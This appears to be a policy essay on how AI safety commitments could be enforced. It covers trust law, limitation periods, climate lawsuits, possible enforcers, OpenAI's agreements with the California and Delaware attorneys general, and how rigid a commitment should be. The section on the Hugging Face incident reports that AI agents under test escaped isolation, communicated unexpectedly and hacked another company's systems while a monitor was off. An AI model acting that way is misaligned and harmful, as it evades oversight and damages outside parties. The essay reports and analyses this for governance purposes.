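The code addresses bad enforcers most explicitly in its section on trusts for animals, which lets anyone interested in the animal's welfare ask a court to appoint an enforcer or remove the existing one. The section on other purpose trusts lacks this provision. The founders of an AI trust could include a similar term letting, say, a university or a public health body ask a court to replace an enforcer who does nothing.

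### How delay defeats a claim

Someone with standing can still lose a claim by waiting too long to sue. A limitation period is a fixed deadline for suing. Laches is a more flexible defence that lets a court refuse a claim if the plaintiff delayed unreasonably and the delay harmed the defendant, for example because witnesses have died.

Under the Uniform Trust Code, a beneficiary has one year to sue after being sent a report that adequately discloses a possible breach and states the deadline. Without such a report, the beneficiary has five years (six in Maine) from the earliest of the trustee's departure, the end of the beneficiary's interest or the end of the trust. If a trustee leaves in 2030 without reporting a breach, a beneficiary of a continuing trust can sue until 2035 under the uniform text. If the trustee sent a proper report in June 2027, the deadline is June 2028.

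A trustee's report can start the time limit for a beneficiary to sue even if it does not describe the breach outright, as long as it contains enough to make the beneficiary inquire. This rule gives trustees a reason to be open, but it also protects a trustee who only hints at the breach deep in a long report. An AI developer might similarly argue that it gave the public enough information by briefly mentioning "revised testing" in a long risk report.

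Defendants can sometimes raise these defences against public officials too. *Gilmore v. Tauber* (1996), a Virginia case, observes that most opinions on the question allow defendants to raise laches against an attorney general who is enforcing a charitable trust, although courts are reluctant to apply it. It can help a plaintiff not to have known about the breach. In a case published by the Arkansas Judiciary, trustees had lent a charitable trust's money to a school district, and the court let the beneficiary sue to recover it because the beneficiary had not known about the loan.

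Slow breaches are harder to deal with than hidden ones. Suppose a company promises 100 hours of expert testing before each release but cuts the time by 5% with every new model. No single cut seems worth a lawsuit, but at two models a year, testing falls to about 49 hours after seven years. By then, a five-year limitation period that ran separately from each cut would have expired for the earliest ones. The company could also argue that everyone had accepted the shorter tests.

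A commitment can prevent much of this by treating every release as subject to a separate promise to meet the original standard. The fourteenth model would then be 51 hours short of that standard, regardless of what had happened with the thirteenth. The commitment can also say that the limitation period starts only when the company plainly notifies the enforcer of what it has changed.

### Lawsuits on behalf of future people

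Three climate and environmental cases show how far courts will go for people who cannot yet sue.

In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of Filipino children and their parents asked the courts to cancel every timber licence in the country. Their complaint alleged that only 850,000 hectares of virgin rainforest remained, while the government had licensed companies to log 3.89 million hectares. The Supreme Court of the Philippines held that the children could sue for themselves, others of their generation and future generations. It based the ruling on each generation's responsibility to preserve nature for the next and on a constitutional right to a healthy environment.

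The ruling, famous for recognising the unborn, decided less than people often suppose. It revived a lawsuit that a trial judge had dismissed, but it did not cancel any licences. Before a court could do that, the children would have had to add the licence holders as defendants. The children could have sued on their own behalf, so the case did not test whether a suit could proceed on behalf of unborn people alone. Justice Florentino Feliciano, who agreed with the result, worried that such a broad right gave judges too little specific law to apply.

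In *Climate Change* (2021), usually called *Neubauer v. Germany*, Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, reached a stronger result through more cautious reasoning. Germany's climate statute required a 55% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, but didn't specify enough about the years after that. The court reasoned that Germany could emit only a limited amount of additional carbon dioxide and still meet its temperature goal, so the more it emitted before 2030, the more severely it would have to restrict people's freedom afterwards.

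The court could protect the future through people who were already alive, because the young complainants would themselves live under the later restrictions. The emissions that made those restrictions necessary were practically irreversible, so a lawsuit might come too late if the complainants had to wait for the restrictions to arrive. The court held that the unborn do not yet have rights of their own, although the state has a duty to protect them. It also refused to let environmental associations sue as advocates for nature. Complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use the argument about future freedom, because German restrictions would not apply to them.

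The German court ordered parliament to add rules by the end of 2022 for the period after 2030. Parliament did so in 2021 and raised the 2030 target to 65%. In 2024 it loosened the statute by dropping the binding annual targets for separate parts of the economy. Although the court had compelled one parliament to act, it could not keep a later one from weakening the result.

In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people asked a federal court to make the government prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 an appeals court accepted that some of them had shown real injuries sufficiently linked to government policy. It still ruled against them, two to one, because it thought judges had no power to design and supervise such a plan. The US Supreme Court declined to revive the case in 2025.

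*Neubauer* offers the most useful reasoning for AI. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, so anyone the release would endanger has a good argument for being heard first. But the German complainants had constitutional rights against the state, and a company's voluntary policy gives the public no comparable right. *Juliana* suggests that an enforcer should ask for something a judge can easily order, such as a delay until an outside test is finished, rather than a general plan to make AI safe.

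### Commissioners for future generations

Some countries have appointed an official to speak for future people, so nobody has to find a suitable plaintiff. Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. The commissioner could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop illegal activity and ask courts to review environmental permits. A new government later reorganised the country's ombudsmen, and from 2012 the job became a deputy's post under a general commissioner, with less independent power.

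Wales created a commissioner under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The commissioner can review how public bodies take account of the long term and recommend changes, but cannot block a decision. A public body must publish its response and normally has to follow the recommendations or explain why not. In 2019 the Welsh government abandoned a new motorway that the commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. The government also had doubts about the cost, so her influence is hard to measure.

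The Welsh model has an advantage for AI because the official can draw attention to a slow decline in safeguards without proving a legal breach. It would be weak protection against a company willing to publish an excuse. The Hungarian model lets the official make stronger threats, but an office that annoys the government needs protection from it.

### Who could enforce an AI commitment

Each of the likely candidates has a different source of power.

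| Enforcer | Source of its right | What it could obtain | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State officials | A statute or a legal settlement | Penalties or, where the law allows, a court order | Too few specialists, or political pressure |
| Rival companies | A mutual contract | Damages or an order to keep the promise | All of them agree to relax it |
| Employees | Whistleblower law | Protection from retaliation | Fear for their careers, or shares in the company |
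| Insurers | The terms of a policy | Higher premiums or a refusal to pay | They lose only up to the policy limit |
| Auditors | A contract or a statute | Access, and a public finding of breach | They depend on the company for fees |
| Citizens | A statute that lets them sue | A court order or penalties | They cannot see what happens inside |

A contract among rival companies could be a promising way to enforce a commitment. A company that has delayed its own model has a strong reason to notice when a competitor doesn't, and its engineers can understand the evidence. The contract would also supply the second party that Schelling thought a promise needs. But if every company wants to release at once, they can normally agree to change the contract. An agreement to hold back products could also break competition law unless a government approved it.

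Under American contract law, two parties can give an outsider the right to enforce their contract, and can agree not to change that right without the outsider's consent. AI companies could give this right to an independent safety body, which would make it harder for them to jointly abandon a commitment. The contract should entitle the body to a court order as well as money, since damages paid after a catastrophe would be of little use.

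Employees are usually better at discovering a breach than at stopping one. In the Missouri case, the executors learned from Sandra Faucher that the charity was misusing their gift. She had pitched the project to them two years earlier as one of the charity's senior staff. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations. The statute lets them sue over retaliation but not to stop a release, and it leaves suits for penalties to the attorney general.

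Insurers can insist on safeguards before anyone gets hurt, and unlike a regulator, they don't need to prove a violation. But if a policy pays up to $500 million and a dangerous model causes $50 billion of harm, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss and has little financial reason to care about the other 99%. Auditors may see exactly how dangerous the model is, but unless a contract or statute gives them the right to sue, they can only publish what they find or refuse to approve the model.

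Congress has often let citizens enforce environmental law. Under the Clean Water Act, people affected by illegal pollution can sue the polluter, but they must usually give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the case. Any penalties go to the Treasury. A citizens' suit against an AI company would be harder to win because companies test their models' safety in private, so citizens can't gather evidence the way they can by sampling a river.

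### Many enforcers or few

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Enforcement of charitable gift or trust* allows the settlor, the attorney general, the district attorney, any beneficiary and "any other interested party" to enforce a charitable trust. If an AI commitment had the same range of enforcers, a company or government would have to win over all of them to prevent a lawsuit. If each of five enforcers had a 40% chance of missing or ignoring a breach, and their failures were independent, the chance of all five failing would be about 1%.

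The five enforcers' failures would not really be independent, because most of them would rely on what the company chose to publish. Adding enforcers will not help much if they all read the same misleading report. The *Smithers* case supports having at least two, since the hospital offered much more after the widow sued. But she was useful because she had obtained accounts that the attorney general had not seen.

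Courts restrict standing to sue charities mainly because they fear that the charities will spend their money on lawyers. An AI company would face that risk and a few others. A competitor could sue to delay a launch or obtain trade secrets. One court might order a company to withdraw a model while another approved it. And a trial over whether a model helps people make biological weapons would require evidence that is too dangerous to disclose in open court.

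The US False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, shows how to limit some of these problems. A private person files the complaint in secret, and the government investigates before deciding whether to take over the case. If it declines, the private person can usually continue alone, so government inaction normally does not end the case. The private person receives a share of any money recovered.

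An AI commitment could follow the same order. Employees and auditors would report breaches confidentially to a public official. If the official did not act by a set deadline, a named independent enforcer with its own funding and security-cleared lawyers could go to court. Limiting the private right to sue to this enforcer, and sending every case to one court, would avoid most of the harassment and inconsistency. Because the enforcer can be captured too, a court would need the power to replace it at the request of an outside body.

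The deadlines would have to be much shorter than the 60 days in the Clean Water Act, because a company can release a model in an afternoon. The commitment should require the company to notify both the official and the independent enforcer before each release, then wait long enough for either to go to court.

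## The OpenAI agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI has made written safety promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection with largely matching conditions. Unlike a policy on a website, these promises are ones that someone outside the company can go to court over.

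OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law, Attorney General Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

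OpenAI changed its plan under pressure from the California and Delaware attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests). California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

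### The terms and their weak points

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed has 28 clauses and no expiry date. Some clauses are lasting promises, while others only describe how OpenAI would be organised when the restructuring took effect.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Lasts only while the nonprofit holds its Class N stock |
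| Major changes | The company needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of change | Lasts only while the nonprofit holds its Class N stock |
| Safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission | The mission is broad |
| Halting a release | A nonprofit committee can do so even if the risk thresholds permit release | The committee has no duty to use the power |
| Notice | The attorney general gets 21 days' warning of key changes | He has no veto |
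| Separate directors | A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | No minimum term |
| Public reports | The company reports on its progress towards the mission at least annually | Few required contents |
| Termination | Both parties must consent in writing | No judge has to approve |

### What the nonprofit can give up

Class N, a special class of stock in the company, gives the nonprofit the right to appoint directors and a veto over changes to the company's mission, the sale of major assets and the creation of other stock that can vote on directors. But the memorandum attaches both rights to the stock and leaves the decision to give up the stock "in the control of" the nonprofit's board.

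The nonprofit's directors owe duties to the mission and to the public, so they could not properly give the stock away for just any reason. Attorney General Bonta could sue if they surrendered control to please investors. He would probably know beforehand, because the nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not start until the notice is complete, and he can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense, but the nonprofit can go ahead if he does nothing.

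The safety duty and the committee's powers depend in practice on the nonprofit's Class N stock, though they are not expressly tied to it. Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum, but many of its promises concern what the company will do. The nonprofit keeps those promises by controlling the company. Without its Class N stock, the nonprofit would have to rely on the company's charter and on its contracts with the company.

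Ordinary shareholders also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that two-thirds of the shareholder vote can remove a director, although shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the company's common equity when the restructuring closed. If every share carried one vote, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would have taken about 90% of the remaining votes. Not For Private Gain estimates that later fundraising may have cut the nonprofit's stake to about 22%, which would lower that figure to about 86%. The nonprofit would still choose the replacement, but investors could put pressure on a director who kept delaying models.

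A share offering would test these rights. The Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a preliminary filing in June 2026. The nonprofit would have to approve any new stock that could vote on directors. New investors would have reason to ask for such stock, and the nonprofit would have reason to want the offering to succeed, since its stake is worth nearly $200 billion.

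### A duty to consider only the mission

On safety and security issues, the memorandum requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, rather than weigh it against shareholders' interests as they usually must. This is the strongest term in the agreements because shareholders' interests are the most likely reason for a later board to regret an earlier promise.

The exclusion still allows directors to raise financial concerns as arguments about the mission. Suppose a three-month delay would cost OpenAI $2 billion. A director may not argue for release because shareholders would lose the money, but could argue that OpenAI needs it for research that will benefit humanity, or that a less careful rival would serve the market during the delay. A judge would struggle to tell whether the director was making these arguments sincerely.

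A more specific mission would help. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit governance at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that neither mission explicitly mentions safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that leading AI companies all purport to benefit humanity. Ebrahim's criticism of the mission statement is fair, but the duty is expressly about safety, and a court could also read the mission in light of the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that includes long-term safety.

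The Charter contains an if-then commitment that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use. Not For Private Gain argues that this commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

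The mission can also change. The memorandum keeps the nonprofit's mission as it stood at "the Recapitalization" and requires the company's mission to match. The nonprofit would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before letting the company change its mission. Charity law would still limit how the nonprofit could use assets it already held for the old purpose.

### The power to halt a release

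The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore still intervene when a test is saturated or a threshold is badly worded.

This commitment leaves the decision to a named committee and, as is usual with such commitments, no test result obliges that committee to act. A later committee with the same powers could approve every model without breaching the memorandum, unless its members were neglecting their duties or serving shareholders.

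A September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the nonprofit and the company set out the details of the committee's authority. OpenAI has not published either document. It must promptly give the attorney general the contract and any material amendments, so he may see an amendment only after it takes effect. OpenAI must give him advance notice of other material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

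The same clause provides that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to require safeguards. Bonta could argue that this forbids the nonprofit from ever removing the power. OpenAI could reply that a duty to give notice of changes implies a right to make them. Bonta seems to have the better argument about removal, but he would find it harder to challenge a gradual narrowing of the power, such as a rule that the committee reviews only the largest models.

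The attorney general also gets no notice of individual releases. He could learn about a dangerous model at the same time as the public, though he could learn about a planned move of OpenAI's headquarters three weeks in advance.

### Who could sue and who could end the agreement

The memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. It does not give the public a right to sue, and courts rarely let members of the public enforce a government contract unless it clearly gives them that right. Jennings can act on Delaware's conditions. The nonprofit could sue the company over their contract, but most of the directors making that decision also direct the company.

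Delaware law also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit and the public benefit. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. But few shareholders are likely to complain that the company released a profitable model too soon.

Ending the California memorandum requires the written consent of both the nonprofit and the attorney general. It is much better protected than Anthropic's scaling policy, because OpenAI cannot end it alone. But California elects its attorney general every four years, and a later one could agree to end the memorandum without giving a reason, telling the public or asking a judge. Delaware's conditions and the general law of charities would still apply.

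Bonta and OpenAI could have asked a court to enter the terms as a judgment. A judge would then have had to approve any change, as in the Boston jail case. This would also have made it harder for an attorney general to loosen the terms quietly, though no form of agreement can force an official to investigate. A successor who disliked the memorandum could ignore it, which would attract less attention than ending it.

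### The first year

The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence than a policy document because he was describing under oath what had happened. But he did not say publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company gave up anything important.

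Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more, in most cases because nothing public suggested otherwise. It marked three as potentially noncompliant, those covering the duty to consider only the mission, the nonprofit's resources and the independence of the company's directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The group opposed the restructuring, and some of its doubts rest on missing information, but OpenAI could resolve many of them by publishing the relevant documents.

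In early September the nonprofit had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of two companies that are large customers. Sam Altman was the only one who worked for OpenAI, so the company could still call most of its directors independent. Under the memorandum, the company's board decides which directors are independent.

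On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, said Christiano would strengthen the Foundation's oversight.

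Delaware's summary asks only for two directors who are not on the company's board, and even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners produced, accepts that Christiano's appointment met this requirement. A strict reader might still object that the memorandum called for a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was new. The *Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum because nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. If those nine disagreed with the other two about giving up Class N stock, the nine would win. The appointment may matter more inside the committee, which is small and has few other members with Christiano's technical background.

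The committee also needs staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit worked full-time on overseeing the company. At trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to exclude oversight. OpenAI describes the Foundation as controlling the business and "keeping our mission at the center". The memorandum obliges the company to provide staff and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if they disagree. The nonprofit therefore has the right to ask for a proper oversight staff.

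The first public report on the mission was due around the end of October, if "at least annually" runs from the completion of the restructuring. OpenAI had not published one by early September and appears not to have done so by early December. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that the report is not late.

The nonprofit will receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this financial incentive could bias the committee towards speed. The committee's members do not receive those shares, but they help govern a charity that would have more to give away if OpenAI grew faster.

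### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible and later called the incident a potential "warning shot" about loss of control.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Its staff noticed agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems had not been running on these tests.

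OpenAI has said the Safety and Security Committee is overseeing its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems, or whether it had any say in the decision to resume testing. Kolter's testimony cannot settle this, because he gave it in May and described delays to releases.

The models had not been released, but the memorandum gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", which includes work on unreleased models. The safeguards the committee can require could include stopping a test. It could probably have intervened if it had known enough in time, which is why its lack of dedicated staff matters.

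According to Not For Private Gain, the incident calls into question whether the company obeyed its duty to consider only the mission. A breach is possible, but the public facts do not prove one. The duty binds directors, but staff made the known decisions in June and July. Staff could also have been careless without thinking about profit. Proving a breach would require records of which directors knew about the problem and what they considered.

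California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from risky ones.

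OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not decided the case.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum. Those laws apply to OpenAI with or without an agreement. They let him sue the company directly, though it is not a party to the memorandum, and seek civil penalties, which the memorandum does not set. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, without any memorandum, over alleged harm to children and other users.

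The suit also raises doubts about the memorandum's information provisions. OpenAI had agreed to make senior executives available to Bonta's office every quarter and provide timely information about its operations. Bonta now alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, a right to regular meetings did not get him the evidence he needed, and an enforcement clause should include access to internal records.

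### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it roughly $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and others in federal court. He claimed that he had given the money for a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public's benefit, and that his donations had therefore created a charitable trust. He alleged that OpenAI breached the trust by building a business for the profit of its investors and executives.

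OpenAI denied that the donations came with any such restriction. It argued that Musk had known about plans for a for-profit arm and had wanted to control it himself, and that he was now trying to harm a competitor of xAI, which he had founded in 2023. Musk could have a valid claim as a donor and also stand to gain from pursuing it.

Musk also brought Bonta into the case. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported that Bonta asked the judge to remove him, relying partly on the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from private suits in federal court. His office was investigating the restructuring separately and signed the memorandum eight months later. Under its terms, the memorandum does not affect the parties' rights in any other case.

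The trial took place in spring 2026. In May, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. The trust claim had a three-year time limit, so the dispute was about whether Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft the same year.

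If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit was still in control and that investors' profits were capped. By 2024 the change was much more obvious, but it was too late to sue. A founder who wants donors to be able to enforce a commitment should therefore specify in advance when it would be breached, for example on the day any investor's profits are no longer capped.

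Because the claim failed on timing, the case did not settle whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, what its terms were or whether OpenAI broke them. It is therefore weak support for either side's view of the restructuring. Musk said he would appeal. If he won the appeal on timing alone, he would still have to prove the rest of his claim.

The finding does not stop a public official from raising similar questions. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so a claim about events in late 2021 could still be filed in 2031. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved his other rights.

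The lawsuit also made public evidence that was not in the memorandum. Kolter's account of the two delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit came from trial testimony. Musk lost, but without his suit the public might still not know whether the committee had ever used its power.

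## Rigidity, adaptability and the design of rules for change

OpenAI's nonprofit and California's attorney general can end their memorandum whenever they both agree. A well-designed commitment would be harder to abandon and easier to correct. These aims conflict because people can use a procedure for fixing bad rules to escape good ones too.

### The case for rigidity

The main argument for rigidity is time inconsistency. People are most likely to use discretion when they have the strongest reasons to misuse it, such as when a company has a model ready to launch.

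Patent law reflects this argument. Kydland and Prescott point out that once somebody has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. Few people think governments should do this, because inventors would expect it and invest less.

Discretion can also be costly without bringing any benefit. In Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, unemployment is

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x),

where u* is the natural rate of unemployment, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect and λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below the natural rate only by creating more inflation than people expect. Suppose the natural rate is 5%. People know the government is tempted to surprise them, so they expect 6% inflation. The government then produces 6%, and unemployment stays at 5%. If a rule had forced it to keep prices stable, unemployment would have been the same,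 without the inflation.

By the same logic, a company that keeps the right to waive its safeguards may lose the trust it hoped to gain, even if it never uses that right. This assumes that people take such terms into account, but many who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause gave little weight to its amendment clause.

An absolute rule is also easier to enforce, because an outsider only has to find out whether the company released the model, not whether it had a good enough reason. The rule restrains careless and dishonest successors too, which matters because the drafters have no say in who succeeds them.

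### The case for adaptability

The people who write the first rules for a technology usually know less about it than their successors, so their rules may be too weak as well as too strict. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, developed countries had to halve their production of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and air conditioners, by 2000. Kaniaru, Shende and Zaelke (2008), in *Landmark Agreement to Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, call this target "woefully inadequate" for the ozone layer, although a diplomatic triumph at the time. If nobody could have changed the treaty, the target would have been permanent.

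An absolute rule can also have cruel results in cases its drafters did not imagine. The St. Louis Fed gives the example of a river that seldom floods but one day sweeps away homes. Under a rule of "no bailout, period", the government would have to refuse to help even blameless victims.

If nobody updates a rule, people may eventually discard all of it. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a history of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress renewed this requirement for 25 years in 2006, but kept choosing the places with a formula based on data from the 1960s and 1970s. The Supreme Court struck down the formula in 2013 because it was out of date. The approval requirement is still in the statute, but without a formula it applies almost nowhere.

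### A fixed minimum with freedom above it

Halac and Yared, economists who study limits on government borrowing, note that no fiscal constitution can prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) use a model of saving to study where to allow discretion.

A woman decides today how far to restrict what she may spend next year. By then she will know how badly she needs the money, but she will also be tempted to spend too much. Let c be what she spends next year, k what she saves and θ the urgency of her need. Today she wants her later self to maximise

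θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure the value of spending and saving. Next year she will instead maximise

θU(c) + βW(k),

with β less than 1. If β is 0.5, she will give her savings half the weight she now thinks they deserve.

Only a person's later self will know how urgent her need to spend is, so she can always claim that it is urgent. Under certain assumptions about how needs vary, the earlier self's best restriction is to require a minimum amount of saving and leave the later self free to save more. Without a minimum, a later self with the most urgent need would spend more than the earlier self would have wanted in any circumstances, so the earlier self gains nothing by allowing it. The equivalent for an AI company is a fixed minimum of safeguards that it is free to exceed.

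In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best arrangement may include "money burning", where someone who claims an urgent need has to give up some money for nothing. A company could similarly be required to forfeit something each time it used an exception, which would discourage it from requesting exceptions without a strong reason.

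The conflict between rigidity and adaptability disappears if an outsider can verify the need for change, because the rule can then allow change only when that need exists. Better outside testing of AI models would therefore make rigid rules less necessary.

### Locking in mistaken values

A lasting rule can also preserve its authors' moral mistakes. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" for the extreme case, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time.

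Girard College in Philadelphia shows how hard people may work to keep a bad rule. Stephen Girard's will limited admission to white boys. In 1957 the US Supreme Court held that the public board running the school could not turn away Black applicants. A Philadelphia court responded by appointing private trustees, who continued to exclude them. The school admitted its first Black students in 1968, more than 130 years after Girard died.

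Release conditions carry less of this risk than most lasting rules, because a later board can still release a model that its predecessors withheld. But commitments can do moral damage in other ways. A list of governments with approved access may include one that later turns on its own citizens, and a permanent ban on release could leave a few companies with sole use of the most powerful models. Drafters should therefore entrench only aims that later generations will almost certainly share, such as preventing mass killing, and leave a lawful way to revise even those.

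### When an absolute rule beats a reviewer

A simple model with invented figures can show when it is worth letting anyone grant exceptions. Suppose that over many years a company makes 100 requests to relax its commitment, of which 20 are justified. A strict reviewer grants 10 of the justified requests and 4 of the 80 unjustified ones. An absolute rule allows none. Refusing a justified request does 1 unit of harm, and granting an unjustified one does r units.

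The strict reviewer wrongly refuses 10 requests and wrongly allows 4 releases. The absolute rule wrongly refuses 20 requests but wrongly allows no releases. If a wrongly allowed release does r times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the total harm is 4r + 10 under the reviewer and 20 under the rule, so the rule does less harm when r is greater than 2.5.

This break-even point is the ratio of justified to unjustified requests that the reviewer grants, here 10 ÷ 4. It is higher for a better reviewer.

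| Reviewer | Justified requests granted (of 20) | Unjustified requests granted (of 80) | Total cost | Absolute rule is cheaper if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 4 | 4r + 10 | 2.5 |
| Better | 15 | 1 | r + 5 | 15 |
| Captured by the company | 18 | 40 | 40r + 2 | 0.45 |

For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, r might be 1,000 or more. A reviewer who granted 15 of the 20 justified requests could then make only about one wrongful release in every 6,700 requests before an absolute rule became the better choice. At ten requests a year, it would take centuries to find out whether any reviewer met that standard. On these figures, an absolute rule looks best for the most severe dangers.

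But the model covers only the case where the absolute rule survives. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people get frustrated enough to scrap it and allow all 100 releases. Its expected loss is then 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 80r, or 19 + 4r, which is 9 more than the strict reviewer's for any value of r. If the chance that people scrap the rule is 5% or higher, the strict reviewer is the better choice however bad a wrongful release would be.

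A rule with a reviewer can also collapse. If its chance of collapse were 10% and r were very large, the absolute rule would be worse only if its own chance of collapse exceeded about 14.5%. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether allowing exceptions makes people less likely to scrap the whole rule. Anthropic's experience is slight evidence that it doesn't, since its policy had a wide escape clause and the company still removed the general duty to pause.

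The model also treats the number of requests as fixed. If the company learns that one unjustified request in twenty succeeds, it may make more of them. With 160 unjustified requests instead of 80, the strict reviewer would wrongly allow 8 releases, and the break-even point would fall to 1.25. Some refusals also do more harm than others. Withholding an AI model that could design a vaccine during an epidemic might lead to many deaths.

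### How the Montreal Protocol changes

The Montreal Protocol has one procedure for changing how fast countries must cut a chemical and a slower one for adding new chemicals. The table draws on two texts from the Centre for International Law, the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* and the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, which contains the general rules on amendment.

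| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The size and timing of cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers | Which chemicals the treaty covers |
| Notice before the vote | Six months | Six months |
| Vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | Two-thirds of those voting |
| Whom it binds | Every party | Only parties that ratify it |
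| When it takes effect | Normally six months after official notice | After enough countries have ratified it |

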